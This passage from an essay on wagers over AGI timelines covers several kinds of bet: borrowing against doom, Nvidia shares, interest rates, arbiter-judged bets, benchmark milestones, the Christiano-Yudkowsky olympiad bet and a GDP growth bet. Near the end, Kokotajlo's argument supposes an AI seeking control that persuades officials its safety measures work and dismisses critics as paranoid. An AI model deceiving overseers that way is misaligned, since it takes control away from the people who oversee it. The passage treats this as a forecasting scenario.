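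Caplan's charge depends on lenders cooperating, and they seldom lend much more than a borrower can offer as security. Someone who gives doom a 50 per cent chance must also be able to manage the debt if it doesn't happen. Kokotajlo had also said in 2020 that modest sums would add little to his work. These reasons don't fully explain why well-paid believers with houses and good credit do not borrow more, so Caplan has a point about them.

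Another LessWrong user proposed betting on laws instead. Someone who fears AI could bet that the United States will impose a moratorium on data centres before 2030. If it does, they can expect to live longer and have more use for the winnings, and if it doesn't, they lose money they expected to have less time to spend. The other side doesn't need an opinion about extinction. Someone replied that money for reducing AI risk might be most useful when good laws narrowly fail, and much less useful once excellent ones have passed. A person who wants to spend the winnings on safety may therefore not know which side to take.

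### Selling shares before AGI arrives

Share prices can rise years before AGI, as soon as other investors come to expect more from AI. A believer can then sell and spend the proceeds before AGI arrives. A 2020 LessWrong post, *After GPT-3, is Nvidia undervalued?*, made the case for buying shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train most large AI models. The company was then worth $260 billion, and the post argued that it could be worth several trillion within 10 to 15 years.

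Later that year, a commenter on Kokotajlo's first question also mentioned Nvidia, by then worth about $360 billion. The commenter wrote that becoming the world's most valuable company would mean only about a sixfold gain, and that it was hard to give that more than a 15 per cent chance within ten years. Kokotajlo answered that he would like to hear of any way to make a million dollars or multiply his savings by ten.

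Nvidia would have done it. In October 2025 it became the first company to reach a value of $5 trillion and was the most valuable in the world (Smith, 2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) described a new record the following October. By mid-November the company had lost first place (Thoelcke, 2026, *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and its value fell to about $3 trillion. It recovered to about $4 trillion on 23 November, the day the board reinstated him (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*). That is still about 11 times its value when the commenter wrote.

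The gain arrived before AGI and needed no opponent, arbiter or promise of repayment. But few people in 2020 could have known which company to choose, and Kokotajlo had put his money into Google. The fall in November 2026 was related more to one man's job than to beliefs about AI timelines. Even so, the episode shows that a person who expects rapid progress in AI can profit from it while money is still useful, provided other investors come to share that view in time.

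### Betting on interest rates

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a bet on interest rates, which should respond whether AI turns out well or badly. If people expect to be dead soon, they have little reason to save. If they expect to be far richer soon, they also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract money. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

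R = ρ + σg

where R is the real interest rate, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2 to 30 per cent lifts the interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

Their model allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI (AI that causes either explosive growth or extinction) will arrive. A 50 per cent chance of arrival by 2032 would raise the 30-year real interest rate by 6.5 percentage points, and a 50 per cent chance by 2027 would raise it by 13. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either short timelines were wrong or investors were making an enormous mistake. Anyone who believed investors were mistaken could bet against long-term government bonds, which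 lose value when interest rates rise. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund that makes this bet with threefold leverage would gain about 162 per cent.

The fund tends to lose money while its holder waits for AI. A commenter noted that it had lost about 85 per cent over the previous decade and guessed that, without AI, it would lose 80 per cent over the next. An investment of $10,000 would become $26,200 with AI or $2,000 without it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is $14,100, a return of 3.5 per cent a year, which is less than Grilo expected from ordinary shares.

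Even that calculation assumes that interest rates rise before AGI arrives. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what someone would pay for a machine that produces $100 the day after transformative AI. The last owner would get nothing of value, so nobody should buy the machine from the previous owner, and the same logic applies to every earlier sale. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, well-informed investors who expect AGI have no reason to push interest rates up. Rates would rise only if tens of millions of ordinary savers started saving less, and they may not notice in time. Chow and colleagues had conceded that prices would have no time to adjust to an overnight takeover, but they thought that refusing the bet required being quite confident in that scenario. Another commenter noted that fairly few traders are needed to move a market and asked why they would miss what the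 believer sees.

The critic's machine is worthless only if money is worthless too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which wealthier households gain control of more AI labour, so people compete to be rich when it arrives. In that world, a profit made the day before it arrived would be very valuable to anyone who cared about their own share.

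Bond prices have reacted to AI news in more complicated ways than the formula suggests. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites Andrews and Farboodi's finding that US bond yields fell around the release of a set of mostly proprietary models, so someone betting on higher rates would have lost money on those days. Björkegren also studied models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release.

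Chow and colleagues also recommended borrowing at a fixed rate to pay for AI safety work now. This strategy does not depend on anyone else changing their mind. In their example, a person who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of dying out within a year borrows $10 without interest and expects to repay $5 on average. For that person, borrowing would be worthwhile at any real interest rate below 100 per cent. Kokotajlo had preferred this option from the start, for those who can find a lender.

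## How can anyone tell who has won?

A bet on AGI needs a *resolution*, an agreed way of deciding who has won. End-of-the-world bets are easy to resolve. Under the terms on Econlib (2017), the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky depends on whether humans survive. Besiroglu's procedure uses the bettors' own later beliefs. Other bettors have relied on an arbiter's judgement, a set of test results or an economic statistic.

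### Asking an arbiter

Kokotajlo and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel chose a third person, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar, to decide their bet. In a forum comment collected in *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*, Gietelink Oldenziel described the deal he had made with Kokotajlo, probably in mid-2022. Kokotajlo received $1,000 and will owe $1,100 plus inflation if there is no AGI in 2030. He keeps the money if Kumar agrees, on a date written as "6/7/2030", that there is convincing evidence of an operational AGI. If something unforeseen happens, the two bettors will renegotiate in good faith.

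Gietelink Oldenziel gave Kumar some guidelines, which Kokotajlo accepted. An AGI should be able to:

- equal or outperform any human in virtually all relevant domains, at least in theory, ignoring physical tasks it cannot do for lack of a body;
- turn vague instructions into definite tasks and complete them on its own, if a human could;
- solve difficult unsolved mathematics problems that resemble nothing in its training data;
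- withstand hostile questioning at least as well as humans do;
- reason about causes, and about what would have happened otherwise, at least as well as humans do.

He called the list incomplete and "a moving goalpost", and only Kumar may change it. He expected AI to soon beat people at nearly every clearly defined task with plenty of data, mostly because models were getting bigger, and he wanted AGI to mean more than that.

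By the end of 2026, AI had met the mathematics guideline by solving some of the most famous open problems. AI agents also turn loose requests into plans and carry them out, although how reliably is debatable. The first guideline is the hardest to judge, because "any human" sets the standard at the best person in each field, and Kokotajlo himself noted in 2026 that models still could not learn continuously. If Kumar had to decide now, he could reasonably decide for either side.

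Kokotajlo could also lose money when he is right, because he needs convincing evidence to win. If a laboratory secretly kept a superhuman AI confined, Kumar would have no evidence of it and Kokotajlo would have to pay.

In 2025, readers who doubted *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, offered the group many bets. The group soon confirmed two. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not become a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028. The group defines this as an AI that can do the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and more cheaply. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge the bet.

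The other bet is with Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. He will pay $800 if, as of April 2028, *AI 2027* has been as accurate as *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast by Kokotajlo. If it hasn't, he receives $100. The judges will be drawn from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the three best AI systems at the time. At 8 to 1 the group needs only a one in nine chance of winning to break even, yet it said in its announcement that the odds were practically giving money away to Kulveit. No measurement can show which of two long stories was more accurate, so the result could depend on who serves as a judge.

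Most of the other offers depended mainly on whether AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028, and the group did not want to make the same bet repeatedly. It was especially interested in conditional bets about what would happen if such an explosion occurred. These would pay out only if it did, which is when Kokotajlo expects money to be least useful, so the winner would benefit more from the credit for being right than from the money.

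Bettors can also leave the decision to an existing third party. The analyst Samo Burja said on a podcast that AGI would probably not come in the next five years. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an engineer who had left industry to work on AI safety offered to stake $1,000 against Burja's $100 that it would, and suggested settling the bet by a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Neither side would control the decision, but both would have to accept the question's definition of AGI. The engineer would need to be at least 91 per cent confident to break even, assuming that money kept its value.

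### Counting test scores

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30 per cent chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which offered a bet of up to $1,000 on seven milestones. They would win if no more than one had happened by the deadline. People with short timelines could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

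Matthew Barnett later went back over the milestones and found fault with almost all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A single training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing used for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose them this one |
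| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% at the first attempt on the hardest programming problems in APPS | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was perhaps easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought they were right |
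| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on 2030. To break even on average, Tomás B. needed a 50 per cent chance that at least two milestones would happen in time, and Helm-Burger needed a 75 per cent chance.

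Readers objected that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse both bets, because the post put the danger at only a little over 30 per cent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely. He said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent when robots couldn't yet wash dishes. One reader answered that an AGI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. The original poster imagined an AI that was extremely good at software engineering but understood the physical world little better than existing systems did.

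Other readers thought that giving even odds to so much progress by 2026 amounted to having a short timeline. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) and transforming the economy. His reply defends his consistency, but it also means the bet could not show which side was right about AGI.

The believers' winnings might also come too late to be useful. One reader complained that the 2030 bet would tie up money for eight years to earn 33 per cent, which is less than 4 per cent a year. Helm-Burger didn't mind, because he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously and the sum would not change how he lived. He was also betting on "frightening progress", not on an AI takeover before the deadline. Another reader pointed out that the credit for being right would also come too late, because people needed to know beforehand that timelines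 were short.

In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50 per cent on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems and saw that many were simple exercises. The low previous record of 6.9 per cent no longer surprised him, because it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50 per cent for 2026 and 25 per cent for 2030. When a reader offered to replace MATH with something harder and bet again, he declined because he knew of no good substitute.

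Detailed terms did not prevent disputes. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, readers argued over whether its high average score on MMLU meant it had passed 80 per cent on every task. One reader suggested that a £900 million supercomputer planned by the British government would satisfy the $1 billion condition. Barnett explained that the condition referred to the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine. He added that he was considering paying early because he did not want to spend years listening to people declare victory. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

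Another reader wanted to take the 2030 bet, but only if a deliberate slowdown by the major laboratories would cancel it. Someone asked whether OpenAI had already slowed down by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it. The reader wasn't sure, which suggests that the clause would have needed its own arbiter.

After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, but he disagreed. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought regulation, war or other setbacks could separate the two milestones by decades, so losing the bet did not commit him to the view he had bet against. He also blamed the result partly on tests that were easier than they looked, which the loser of almost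 any bet on a benchmark could do.

### A medal as a bet on takeoff

Barnett and Besiroglu took their criteria for the olympiad gold medal from a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over some years before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden takeoff.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event that would reveal who was right before it was too late. Christiano was willing to give a better than 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could have won before 2045 only once the end of the world looked too close for those four years of growth to happen first. Christiano found this unsatisfying. The disagreement they managed to specify was about mathematics.

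*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. They staked no money. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit", a measured increase in how much other people should trust his forecasts.

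The size of the credit depends on the ratio between the probabilities the two men gave to what actually happened:

- With a gold medal, log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.
- Without one, log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano.

One bit means that someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A commenter thought this far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and proposed a factor of about 1.05. Christiano accepted that a very small update would be reasonable.

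He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very sudden one, from 30 to 50 per cent. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on their deeper disagreements, because few people had invested in automated mathematics, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and because solving olympiad problems had little economic value.

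Even this test left room for argument. According to a note on Manifold's public betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano and Yudkowsky had sometimes given the deadline as the end of 2025 and sometimes as the olympiad, which takes place in the summer. Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems after that year's contest. The market would pay out as soon as Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a similar bet for money with Michael Vassar, in which Mowshowitz would settle any disagreement.

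OpenAI and Google both achieved gold-medal results in July 2025. Christiano confirmed the condition had been met, and the Manifold market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Both men had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky was less surprised. The result is good evidence that AI was improving faster than Christiano had expected.

The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. An AI from Google had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and going from silver to gold in a year looks more like steady improvement than a sudden jump. That fits Christiano's general picture even though he lost the bet. By the time the result came in, one commenter had lost track of which underlying views had led to the disagreement.

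### Waiting for economic growth

Economic statistics are harder to dismiss as too easy a test. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the philosopher William MacAskill stakes $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Albanie and Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. At these 4-to-1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20 per cent chance of winning and money keeps its value.

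That side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × M

where y(Q) is US output per person in that quarter, after inflation, and M is its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Comparing with the previous peak stops a recovery from a recession counting as explosive growth. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3 per cent in a year, but it would have to reach 115 to win the bet.

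The bettors will divide output by the number of humans, even if government statisticians start counting AI systems as people. That change would lower official output per person but would not affect who wins. The bettors will also adjust all payments for consumer price inflation since August 2026, which protects the winner's purchasing power.

If growth reaches 15 per cent in, say, 2030, the bet settles as soon as the government publishes the figure, without waiting for 2034. If the result is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. If the result is still ambiguous, or the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter, whom the bettors have not yet chosen, will decide. The bettors put nothing in escrow, so the winners would have to trust the losers to honour the result.

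Settling the bet early helps the believers, though perhaps not enough. If MacAskill expected a dollar to be only a tenth as useful after such growth, the bet would be worth taking only if he put the probability of that growth above 71 per cent, rather than 20. His winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival, so their value to him depends on whether such work could still make a difference by then.

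In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that faster growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the total output of an economy) might not coincide with the point of no return. Both would result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and follow those advances after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to explain why.

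He described several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still be the power behind a political leader. Speeding up the whole economy also requires designing products, testing them and building factories, which could take years. An AI seeking control might only need to persuade officials that its safety measures work and that the people asking for more are paranoid. Or rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so it never contributes to economic growth.

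Kokotajlo drew a historical parallel: European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. He thought that much of the world had passed something like a point of no return long before this was visible in the economic figures. But he warned against relying on one imperfect analogy, and accepted that growth could accelerate at the same time as the point of no return or even years before it. His argument therefore shows only that growth is an unreliable warning.

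If Kokotajlo's scenario came true, MacAskill's side could be right about the power of AI and still lose the bet, because growth might not reach 15 per cent by the end of 2033. Kokotajlo preferred a definition that captured what he cared about, even if making it precise took a lot of work. His own 2030 bet fits this preference, since it leaves the meaning of AGI to Kumar. Only about $1,000 was at stake, so he and Gietelink Oldenziel could risk trusting one person's judgement. The growth bettors may have to pay as much as $240,000, so they had more reason to choose a published figure, even one that might rise too late.
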